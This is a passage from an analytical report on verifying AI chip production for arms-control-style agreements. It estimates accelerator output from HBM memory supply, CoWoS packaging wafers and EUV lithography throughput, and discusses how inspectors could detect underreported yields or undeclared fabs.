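| Rubin Ultra as announced | 16 | 1 TB | 0.9 million |
| Rubin Ultra, 12-high HBM4E | 8 | 384 GB | 2.5 million |
| Rubin Ultra, 12-high HBM4 | 8 | 288 GB | 3.3 million |
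| Rubin Ultra, 8-high HBM4E | 8 | 256 GB | 3.7 million |
| Rubin Ultra, 8-high HBM4 | 8 | 192 GB | 4.9 million |

In May 2025 TrendForce forecast that makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion gigabytes) of HBM in 2026. That would be enough for either about 12.4 million accelerators with 288 GB each or 44.5 million H100s.

Converting between chip counts and memory requires knowing the product mix, which companies do not always publish. Nvidia, for instance, reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to infer the split from scattered public statements. These suggested that H200s rose from about 5% of the total in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. A million chips would contain about 83 million GB of memory in the earlier mix and about 132 million GB in the later one. Memory per chip is also changing in custom AI chips such as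 Google's and Amazon's. DRAMeXchange put it at 96 or 192 GB before 2026, rising to 216 or 288 GB during 2026.

Memory stacks are a more consistent basis than gigabytes for estimating the number of chips. The B200, B300 and Rubin each use eight stacks, although their memory ranges from 192 to 288 GB, so a million stacks would supply about 119,000 of any of them.

### When designers change the memory

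Nvidia originally announced Rubin Ultra with 1 TB of HBM4E. In August 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia was comparing its original 12-high HBM4E design with 8-high HBM4E and with 8-high and 12-high HBM4, because DRAM supply was tight and it was unclear when HBM4E would pass customers' tests. Reports that month also described samples with 192 and 256 GB, which are 33% and 11% below Rubin's 288 GB, as Kwon (2026) noted on iNews24. These sizes match eight 8-high stacks of HBM4 and HBM4E, respectively. By September Nvidia was leaning towards 8-high stacks, according to Wang (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*.

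AMD may make similar changes. According to Kwon, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that all its customers were looking at how to optimise memory, and that AMD could adjust the amount where more memory did little to lower the total cost of a task. Some cloud companies that design their own accelerators were also considering using less memory.

If Nvidia shipped Rubin Ultra with 192 GB of memory, an inspector who assumed 384 GB would undercount by half, and one who assumed the announced 1 TB would undercount by a factor of five. Counting stacks instead of gigabytes would remove the error from shorter stacks, but not the error from cutting the number of stacks from 16 to 8.

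Halving a chip's memory leaves its peak arithmetic speed unchanged, so the same memory supply could support twice as many H100-equivalents. But the chips would be less useful for large models. A model that fills 3,072 GB needs eight accelerators with 384 GB each, or sixteen with 192 GB. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, expects cloud companies and AI developers to rethink how many GPUs they need. For the largest models, total memory may be a better guide to what an owner can run than the number of accelerators.

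### Strengths and weaknesses of the count

Inspectors would have only three main suppliers to visit. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, by Counterpoint Research's rounded estimates. Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip, so buyers have a strong commercial reason to keep track of it. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of component spending in late 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

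Small counting errors matter less for HBM than for logic because HBM has few uses outside AI accelerators. One percent of the 2026 HBM forecast would supply about 124,000 accelerators with 288 GB each, while one percent of 2025's advanced logic wafers would yield roughly 725,000 two-die accelerators.

Stockpiles make the count less reliable, because a stack can sit in a warehouse for months before anyone attaches it to a processor. Memory shipped this year may therefore end up in next year's chips. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory is for GPUs and that HBM makes up 30% to 70% of the raw materials in that share. Those assumptions imply $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM, compared with a world market of about $11 billion in the previous quarter. Google and Amazon rely on manufacturing partners, so their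 accounts do not show this memory.

Memory makers can also switch production between HBM and ordinary DRAM, so a DRAM fab's wafer capacity sets only a loose limit on its HBM output. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* cites TrendForce's view that makers could move capacity to ordinary DRAM if buyers refused their HBM prices. Inspectors would learn more about HBM output from the tools that etch the vertical holes, thin the wafers and bond the layers, since HBM needs those steps and most ordinary DRAM does not.

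Some AI accelerators, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, keep their working data on the logic silicon and use no HBM. Epoch AI's sales data exclude both companies, so neither a memory count nor a comparison with those sales would reveal their chips. Inspectors would have to find them by monitoring logic wafers.

### Estimating supply from revenue

Without access to the plants, outsiders have to work from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates the world HBM market in each quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share:

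$$\text{world HBM market} = \frac{\text{supplier's HBM revenue}}{\text{supplier's market share}}$$

Epoch AI estimates high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue mainly from SK hynix and Micron figures. For SK hynix, it multiplies the company's DRAM revenue by the share the company attributes to HBM, roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron has sometimes disclosed its HBM revenue, such as nearly $2 billion in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2025. Epoch AI takes market shares from Counterpoint, picks the more informative estimate for each quarter, and checks the totals against annual market sizes.

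| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |

The estimate for the world is uncertain whichever supplier it is based on. If HBM was 28% or 32% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue rather than 30%, the estimate would change by 7%. Micron's revenue figure is firmer, but its market share is small, so an error in that share changes the estimate more. If Counterpoint gave 18% and the true share was 15%, the estimate would be 17% too low. The same three-point error for a supplier with half the market would make it 6% too low.

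Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than any one quarter. The totals agree with Micron's public figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, and Goldman Sachs put 2025 at $36 billion. This agreement is not an independent test, because Epoch AI fitted its quarterly estimates to the annual figures and Micron is a source for both. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI shifted the 2025 window back by eight weeks to match when packaging plants would have used the memory, and got a market of $31.6 billion.

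All these figures are in dollars, which are becoming a poor guide to quantity. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), citing the Korea Economic Daily, reports that the price of a 36 GB HBM4 stack may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. At the lower price, $10 billion buys 16.7 million stacks, enough for about 2 million accelerators with eight stacks each. At the higher price, it buys enough for fewer than 1 million. If the price does rise, applying the 2026 price to $10 billion of 2027 revenue would overcount accelerators by about a million.

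### The shortage in late 2026

SK hynix said in October 2026 that customers had asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029 if orders still under negotiation are included (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030*, 2026). TrendForce expects the industry to ship 50% to 60% more gigabits of HBM in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

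The shortage makes counting easier because makers have few unsold stacks and their contracts record who is due to receive much of future output. New fabs take more than three years to build, according to Dan Kim of TechInsights, so a large new source should not appear suddenly. But scarcity also makes diversion more profitable. Chinese companies have sought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, Popa reports.

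### Export controls and CXMT

Chinese buyers turned to those channels after the United States extended its export controls to HBM in December 2024. BIS based the rule on memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China, with an exception for some slower stacks. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. An HBM3E stack with a bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes per second and an area of 121 mm² has a density of about 10.

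The rule also covers stacks that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea, because their production depends on US technology. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the controls on the processor instead. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the rule took effect at the end of the month, which helps explain why a large part of that quarter's supply matched no known chip.

BIS has since added HBM to its foundry rule too. From 2027, the rule sets a stricter transistor limit for packages that contain HBM. US rules still restricted shipments of foreign HBM to China in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*.

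CXMT is trying to fill the gap. By the end of August 2026 it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which cites The Information. In October Reuters reported yields of 20% to 30% and a plan to start limited production within two months. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of 30% for the wafer stage and 70% for stacking, which multiply to 21%. One of Reuters's sources said the memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. EconoTimes reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in limited volume by early December.

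A count at the three main suppliers would miss this memory, and their yields would be misleading for CXMT. Applying SK hynix's 70% yield to CXMT's wafers would overstate its output by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. If CXMT later raised its yield from 20% to 70%, an estimate using the old yield would be too low, because the same wafers would produce 3.5 times as many stacks without any new fab for outsiders to notice. CXMT also has ordinary capacity it could convert, since it already earns about 10% of world DRAM revenue, although Choi expects most of its new capacity to go to ordinary memory for now.

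Low yields also make it easier to falsely report working stacks as scrap. If CXMT's true yield were 30% and it declared 25%, it would be hiding one in six working stacks. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects, which would outnumber the declared good stacks by three to one.

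## Counting finished packages

The packaging line assembles logic dies and memory stacks into accelerators. Inspectors there can watch the parts go into each product, whereas at earlier stages they have to infer how many dies and how many gigabytes it will use.

### Along the line

The line starts with the interposer, which has wiring but no transistors. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for CoWoS-S, the original version of TSMC's process. The plant etches holes part of the way into a blank 300 mm wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. A machine places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer, and an oven melts the solder that holds them. The plant then fills the gaps with resin, moulds more resin around the dies, turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about 0.1 mm, which exposes the copper on the back. After adding solder bumps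 there, it saws the wafer into pieces and mounts each on a substrate. The functional test and burn-in follow.

Very large silicon interposers are fragile, so TSMC has two other versions of CoWoS. CoWoS-R uses polymer and copper wiring instead of a silicon sheet. CoWoS-L, the version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS* page recommends one of these two for interposers above about 2,700 mm². The industry measures all three versions in wafers. A "CoWoS wafer" is a wafer of interposers, which is easy to confuse with the wafer that the logic dies came from.

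### One package, one serial number

After the saw separates the packages, each item is one accelerator for the first time in production. The ten parts of a Blackwell accelerator come to the plant from different suppliers, each with its own yield, but an inspector can count the finished packages without knowing any of those yields.

The two sides still have to agree to count packages rather than dies. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned in 2025 to name its Rubin racks NVL144, although each held 72 packages, because the name was based on the number of dies.

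Final test is the natural place to give each package a serial number. Every package goes through it, the tester powers the chip on, and the plant uses the result to decide whether to sell or scrap the package. Existing part numbers can't serve as serial numbers because every unit of a model shares them. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, for example, gives the package as GB100-886N-A1 and the die inside it as GB102-A01. Anyone can grind a printed serial number off the lid or copy it, so the number should also be in the silicon, where software can read it. Nvidia's data center GPUs already report a unique identifier to the software that manages them.

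With a list of serial numbers, inspectors can check individual chips as well as the total. They can pick 50 numbers at random and ask the owners to show them those chips. If a chip in a data center has a number that is not on the list, somebody either made it off the books or altered its number. If two chips have the same number, at least one of the numbers is false. If the plant also records which dies and stacks went into each package, inspectors can trace a suspicious chip back to a particular logic wafer. Keeping the list accurate after the chips leave the factory is a separate problem.

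### Packages per wafer

Outsiders who cannot see the packages have to work out how many fit on a wafer. Nvidia's B300, for example, has eight HBM stacks of about 11 by 11 mm and two logic dies close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once (26 by 33 mm). TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found the same set of parts in the B200.

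If the two dies meet along their 33 mm sides, with four stacks down each side of the pair, the block is 33 + 11 + 11 = 55 mm wide and 26 + 26 = 52 mm high, or 2,860 mm². That is close to the 3.5-reticle size (about 3,000 mm²) at which TSMC has mass-produced CoWoS-L since 2024.

The formula for logic dies gives 23.7 − 12.2, or between 11 and 12 packages per wafer. It is unreliable for pieces this large because it allows only for the average loss at the wafer's edge. Drawing the rectangles on a circle 294 mm across, the usable area of the wafer, gives a better count. Rows of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2 would make 17, but a saw that cuts straight across the wafer requires the columns to line up. This limits the middle row to 4 and the total to 16. Real interposers also need saw lanes and gaps between the parts. If these add 3 mm in each direction, 14 fit.

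Morgan Stanley's analysts also use 14. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, list a figure for each major accelerator, and the table applies the conversion

$$\text{working packages} = \text{wafers} \times \text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}$$

to 10,000 CoWoS wafers.

| Accelerator | Packages per wafer | Working packages at 95% yield | Working packages at 98% yield |
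|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 27 | 256,500 | 264,600 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 17 | 161,500 | 166,600 |
| Google TPUv7 | 16 | 152,000 | 156,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 14 | 133,000 | 137,200 |
| AMD MI400 | 10 | 95,000 | 98,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 76,000 | 78,400 |

Packaging yield has little effect on the estimate, which is a large advantage over counting logic wafers. TSMC says its largest current interposers, at 5.5 reticles, have a yield above 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). This is the company's own figure for a flagship product, and a new design may start lower, as CoWoS-L did. But a drop to 95% would change the estimate by only 3%, whereas mistaking Rubin wafers for B300 wafers would inflate it by 75%.

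Outsiders make that kind of error easily because they see wafer totals and have to guess the product mix. UBS forecast 678,000 CoWoS wafers and 7.4 million GPUs for Nvidia in 2026, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. That is about 11 GPUs per wafer, a plausible average for a mix of Blackwell and Rubin that doesn't match either product alone.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. It would cover about 12,000 mm², so only two or three would fit on a wafer. TSMC is also developing a process that uses rectangular panels instead of wafers, with pilot production planned for mid-2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Once panels are in production, wafers per month will no longer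 measure the whole industry's output. A package with ten compute dies would hold as much logic as five Blackwells, so a register that listed only package counts would understate the growth in computing power.

### TSMC's capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The table compares two sets of outside estimates, in wafers per month at the end of each year.

| End of | TSMC, by Epoch AI's benchmarks | TSMC, by Chan and colleagues | Other packagers, by Chan and colleagues |
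|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 |

Later reports put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 higher still. In June, TrendForce cited a range of 120,000 to 140,000. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), drawing on the Taiwanese site TechNews, gave 130,000, rising to 260,000 by 2028. On these figures, capacity has grown about ninefold in three years.

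Analysts piece such estimates together from supply-chain evidence, some of it public. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) tracked individual sites, including a Zhunan plant that received its occupancy permit on 3 December 2024 and a Tainan plant that TSMC had bought from the display maker Innolux. Anyone who hears about equipment orders can learn of new capacity well before it opens, because packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

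TSMC's forecast that its packaging capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027 can be used as a rough check. Chan and colleagues put capacity at 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022, and five years of 80% growth would bring that to about 190,000. They forecast 165,000 for the end of 2027, while Chen reported market talk of at least 200,000.

Forecasts have been much less reliable than estimates of existing capacity. In December 2024 TrendForce relayed a projection of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, and in mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, expected 88,000. If the true figure is 130,000, both were about a third too low. A government that used the 2024 forecast to set a limit on AI chips would have expected far too few of them.

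Capacity is also only an upper limit on output. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, but only 83% to 86% in the rest of 2025, as new lines opened. Some of the remainder went to other customers and some probably stood idle. The lines have been busier in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). As long as the shortage lasts, capacity is a fair guide to output. But the gap between outsiders' figures of 120,000 and 140,000 wafers a month equals about 270,000 B300s a month, so those figures cannot replace a count inside the plant.

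### What inspectors would see, and what they would miss

Counting finished packages avoids a timing problem with counting wafers and memory, which can be stockpiled before they are made into accelerators. According to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), Nvidia ordered H100 wafers in 2023 long before it could package them, and TSMC kept them almost complete in a "die bank". An estimate of accelerator numbers based on those wafers would have included chips that did not yet exist.

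They can also see what a product is. A customer may describe a die falsely, as Sophgo apparently did, but a large logic die surrounded by HBM stacks is almost certainly an accelerator, whatever the customer calls it. Outsiders who work from wafer totals cannot tell accelerators from other products that use CoWoS. Chan and colleagues allot 90,000 wafers in 2026 to Nvidia's Vera and 50,000 to AMD's Venice, both server processors. At 14 packages per wafer, those 140,000 wafers would look like nearly 2 million accelerators. The error may grow, since Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

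Failed packages are the weak point in monitoring inside the plant. Suppose a line starts 1,000 wafers of B300s. At 14 packages per wafer, it uses 28,000 logic dies and 112,000 HBM stacks. With a yield of 98%, it produces 13,720 working accelerators and 280 failures, which contain 560 dies and 2,240 stacks. If the plant declares a yield of 96%, it can keep 280 working accelerators and report them as scrap, and its use of parts will still match its records.

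Chan and colleagues forecast 5.46 million B300s for 2026. Overstating the failure rate by two percentage points would hide about 109,000 accelerators that year, slightly more than the 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical violation. Inspectors would need to examine the failed packages before the plant destroys them, which is manageable because there are few and each is a large object with its own number. A logic fab could misstate its yield by far more without raising suspicion, because the plausible range is much wider.

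A count at TSMC's packaging plants would not include dies packaged elsewhere, because a designer can take bare dies or whole wafers from the fab and send them to another packager. It would also leave out accelerators that use neither HBM nor an interposer. Comparing the fab's shipments with packagers' receipts would reveal diverted dies only if inspectors knew who all the packagers were.

### Packaging outside TSMC

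TSMC no longer handles almost all advanced packaging. Chan and colleagues put the capacity of Amkor, UMC and ASE at 50,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, or 29% of the combined total, up from 16% two years earlier. Amkor and ASE are contract packagers, which package chips made by other firms, and UMC is a Taiwanese foundry.

The same forecast assigns about 135,000 wafers to Amkor and 140,000 to ASE and its subsidiary SPIL in 2026, together nearly a fifth of world demand. Some of this work is for server processors, but probably not all. Nvidia has 75,000 wafers of CoWoS-S at Amkor, the same number that the analysts allot to the H200. If these are the same wafers, Amkor will package about 2 million H200s in 2026, and inspectors who visited only TSMC would miss them. SPIL also has the licence and equipment to package H100-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L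 packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

Inspectors have one extra check on contract packagers, which have to buy silicon interposers from a foundry such as UMC. Each package needs exactly one interposer, so inspectors could compare the foundry's shipments with the number of packages each firm declares, as they could with the base dies in HBM stacks.

Intel's EMIB-T puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so there is no interposer wafer to count, and inspectors would have to rely on substrates and finished packages. Intel says it can already build systems larger than six reticles, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), which makes EMIB-T a real alternative for the biggest accelerators. Its yield was reportedly about 90% in May 2026. At that rate, inspectors would have five times as many failures to examine as at a plant of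 the same size with a 98% yield. Chan and colleagues' capacity figures do not cover Intel or Samsung, so the capacity of both in 2026 is unclear.

Samsung packaged some of Baidu's accelerators in 2023. It matters for monitoring whatever its volume, because it makes logic dies, HBM and packages. The hypothetical plant that hid 50 accelerators needed false records at three companies, but Samsung could write all three sets itself.

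Packaging capacity is hardest to observe in China. DIGITIMES names SJ Semiconductor as a Chinese supplier but gives no wafer figure for it. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four HBM stacks, so a company other than TSMC must join them to the logic die. Ascend's share of the world's AI chips in 2025 gives a rough idea of the packaging capacity Huawei's suppliers must have had that year. To estimate current capacity, outsiders would need the same clues they use for TSMC, such as building permits and tool orders, which China has strong reasons to hide.

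## Using EUV machines to set an upper limit on output

A fab can misreport how many advanced wafers it makes, but it would have trouble hiding the EUV machines it uses to make them. If inspectors know how many of these machines a fab has, they can work out the largest number of advanced wafers it could have made. This upper limit is loose unless they also know how the fab uses the machines.

### Why a wafer passes through many times

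An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern across a whole wafer. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, described the process in a podcast interview in March 2026. A laser hits droplets of tin, which then give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Mirrors, chiefly from the German firm Zeiss, project the photomask's pattern onto the wafer. The machine prints one reticle-sized area, shifts the wafer and prints the next, repeating this dozens of times to cover the wafer. The wafer then goes through the fab's other steps before returning for its next EUV layer.

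Fabs pay $300 million to $400 million for such a machine because light with a shorter wavelength prints finer features. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the standard relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

*CD* is the smallest feature the machine can print, *λ* is the wavelength, *NA* describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and *k₁* depends on the process. With an illustrative *k₁* of 0.3, an EUV machine with an *NA* of 0.33 can print features as small as about 12 nm in one exposure. The best older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an *NA* of 1.35, can print features as small as about 43 nm.

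Fabs use EUV for the finest layers and cheaper DUV machines for the rest. Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 need EUV. The number of EUV layers has grown with each generation. According to Paul van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*, in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, TSMC's first process with EUV, a version of 7 nm, had up to 4 EUV layers, its 5 nm process has up to 14, and its 3 nm process was to have more than 20. Samsung's 2 nm process will have somewhere in the high 20s, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024).

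### Calculating the limit

The limit on a fab's output is the number of exposures its machines can make, divided by the number each wafer needs:

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{machines} \times \text{wafers per hour} \times \text{hours} \times \text{uptime}}{\text{EUV exposures per wafer}}$$

The industry usually measures an EUV machine's speed in wafers per hour, but each pass through the machine counts as one wafer, so a wafer with 20 EUV layers is counted 20 times.

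Suppose a fab runs a 3 nm process on ten NXE:3800E machines, a current ASML model rated at 220 wafers per hour. A month has about 730 hours, and at Patel's figure of 90% uptime, the machines run for 657 of them. The ten machines could make 10 × 220 × 657 = 1,445,400 exposures a month. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 72,300 wafers.

To convert this into a maximum number of accelerators, inspectors should assume high yields. At a die yield of 85%, a wafer provides 51 working dies of 800 mm². If no packages failed, the fab could supply about 1.8 million two-die accelerators a month. With a die yield of 67% and a packaging yield of 95%, it could supply 1.4 million.

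If this fab declared 90,000 wafers a month, either the declaration would be false or the fab would have more or faster machines than the inspectors knew about, because the known machines could process at most 80,300 even with no downtime. Someone hiding chips would normally declare too few wafers. But a government might declare too many to pass off chips from a secret fab as the output of a known one, or to raise its baseline before a treaty sets quotas as a percentage of past production.

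A declaration well below the limit will probably be more common. If the fab declared 25,000 wafers, its machines would have had time to process another 47,000, and inspectors would want to know how it had used that time.

### How loose the limit is

A gap of that size can have many innocent causes. Patel assumes that an EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour, a third of the NXE:3800E's rating. Van Gerven notes that the rating applies at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Layers that need more light take longer. Older models are also slower. The previous one, the NXE:3600D, is rated at 160 wafers an hour.

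The table shows how the limit for ten machines changes with these inputs. The last column assumes 51 working dies per wafer and no packaging losses.

| Case | Wafers per hour | Uptime | EUV exposures per wafer | Most wafers per month | Most two-die accelerators per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm process, rated speed | 220 | 90% | 20 | 72,300 | 1.8 million |
| 5 nm process | 220 | 90% | 14 | 103,200 | 2.6 million |
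| 2 nm process | 220 | 90% | 28 | 51,600 | 1.3 million |
| Lower uptime | 220 | 75% | 20 | 60,200 | 1.5 million |
| Previous model | 160 | 90% | 20 | 52,600 | 1.3 million |
| Patel's speed | 75 | 90% | 20 | 24,600 | 0.6 million |
| Patel's speed, lower uptime, 2 nm | 75 | 75% | 28 | 14,700 | 0.4 million |

The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of seven for the same ten machines. Knowing that a fab runs TSMC's 3 nm process is not enough to determine the number of exposures, because the N3E variant uses fewer than the original version, according to SemiAnalysis.

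TSMC's fleet provides a rough test of the formula. The company had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024 and has probably reached about 200 since, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that TSMC processed about 1.28 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.17 million at 5 nm. At 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer, they would have needed about 56 million exposures. Even the 130 machines of mid-2024 could have made 225 million in a year at the rated speed of 220 wafers per hour, so a limit based on that speed would have left room for three hidden wafers for every real one. At 75 wafers per hour they could have made 77 million, much closer to the estimate. The comparison is inexact because the fleet has grown, includes slower models and also serves other processes.

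A gap like that would hide a small violation. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical 100,000 H100s would require 2,600 wafers. The H100 belongs to the 5 nm generation, so each wafer would need 14 EUV exposures, for a total of 36,400. At Patel's speed, a single machine could make those exposures in about 22 days.

An inspector can also set the limit too low and wrongly accuse an honest fab. TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV machine handled per day between 2019 and 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. ASML plans a model rated at 260 wafers per hour for 2027 or 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a later one at 400 or more. ASML's newest type, called high-NA, has a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55 and can print in one exposure some layers that would otherwise need two or three. A fab using it would need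 fewer exposures per wafer, so inspectors would have to recalculate the limit.

### What the machine records could add

Inspectors could narrow the range by using records that ASML and its customers already keep, starting with the list of machines shipped. Patel estimates that ASML can make only about 70 EUV machines a year, so a complete list would be short. Delivery is also conspicuous, because ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, sends it on many planes, then reassembles and retests it at the fab, which takes many months. To equip an undeclared EUV fab, a country would need ASML's help or would have to divert a machine from another fab and rebuild it without ASML.

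Shipping lists go out of date as machines change hands. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many owners sell machines they no longer need. Most of the resold machines are DUV, but a register would need to record resales of both EUV and DUV machines, with the chain of responsibility Shavit proposed for chips.

ASML also learns a lot about its machines after delivery because it services and upgrades them. Its service and upgrade sales reached €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth to more machines in use, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to EUV machines. Upgrade records matter to the calculation because an upgrade can raise a machine's speed. In 2025 ASML brought NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs up to the 220-wafer specification.

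ASML already has data on two of the inputs that outsiders have to guess, wafer counts and uptime. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on high-NA machines by the end of 2025, so the company has at least some wafer counts from its customers' fabs. In 2019, ASML put average uptime for EUV machines at about 75%, or 85% for customers that put off updates, according to AnandTech. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that uptime for high-NA machines was 84% in July 2026 and that the target for the fourth quarter was 90%.

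Inspectors could replace the upper limit with an estimate if they had a count of actual exposures. Suppose the ten machines in the example logged 600,000 exposures in a month and the fab declared 25,000 wafers. At 20 exposures each, the declared wafers would account for 500,000 exposures. The remaining 100,000 exposures would be enough for 5,000 more wafers, or about 95,000 two-die accelerators at the middle yields. Some of the excess would come from test wafers and from layers that the fab stripped and printed again because they were misaligned, so inspectors would need to know the normal rate of each.

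Spare-part orders are a cruder check on reported output. The collector mirror, which gathers light from the tin, degrades with use, so a fab that orders many replacements but reports few exposures may be underreporting. But a fab could stockpile parts in advance, and mirror wear may be due more to poor maintenance than to high output.

These records belong to companies, and ASML's customers regard their machines' speed and uptime as commercial secrets. ASML would probably give the records to inspectors only if the Dutch government required it or the customers agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would track new AI chips and control exports of the inputs for making them. A register of lithography machines would serve both purposes.

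### Fabs without EUV machines

The formula gives an upper limit of zero for a fab with no EUV machines, yet some of these fabs make AI chips. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, brought a 7 nm-class process into volume production in 2023 with foreign equipment. Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity depends on ASML's DUV machines.

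These fabs use a technique called multiple patterning. When the lines of a layer are too close together for one DUV exposure, the fab splits the pattern between two or more masks. It prints every second line, processes the wafer and then prints the lines in between. Repeating these steps puts the lines even closer together.

Every additional exposure brings more coating, developing and etching, which lengthens the time a wafer spends in the fab and gives defects more chances to occur. The machine also has to place each pattern precisely between the lines of the last one, and an error of a few nanometres can ruin the die. ASML says that replacing multiple patterning with a single EUV exposure reduces the number of masks and steps and improves yield. (It has an interest in saying so, since it sells the EUV machines, but it also makes the DUV machines that do multiple patterning.)

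Chips made on an older process are also worse. Patel argues that comparing arithmetic speed understates how much worse, because a model has to be split across more chips and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Huawei has partly compensated by putting two dies in one Ascend package. A government that wanted a secret stock of AI chips might accept all of these drawbacks.

Inspectors could apply the same formula to DUV machines, but the limit would be much less useful for AI chips. ASML sells hundreds of DUV machines a year, and they print most of the layers in all kinds of chips, including those for cars and phones. Inspectors would need the fab's own records to tell which machines had worked on AI chips. For a fab like SMIC's, a count of wafers or finished packages would be more useful.

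### China's own lithography machines

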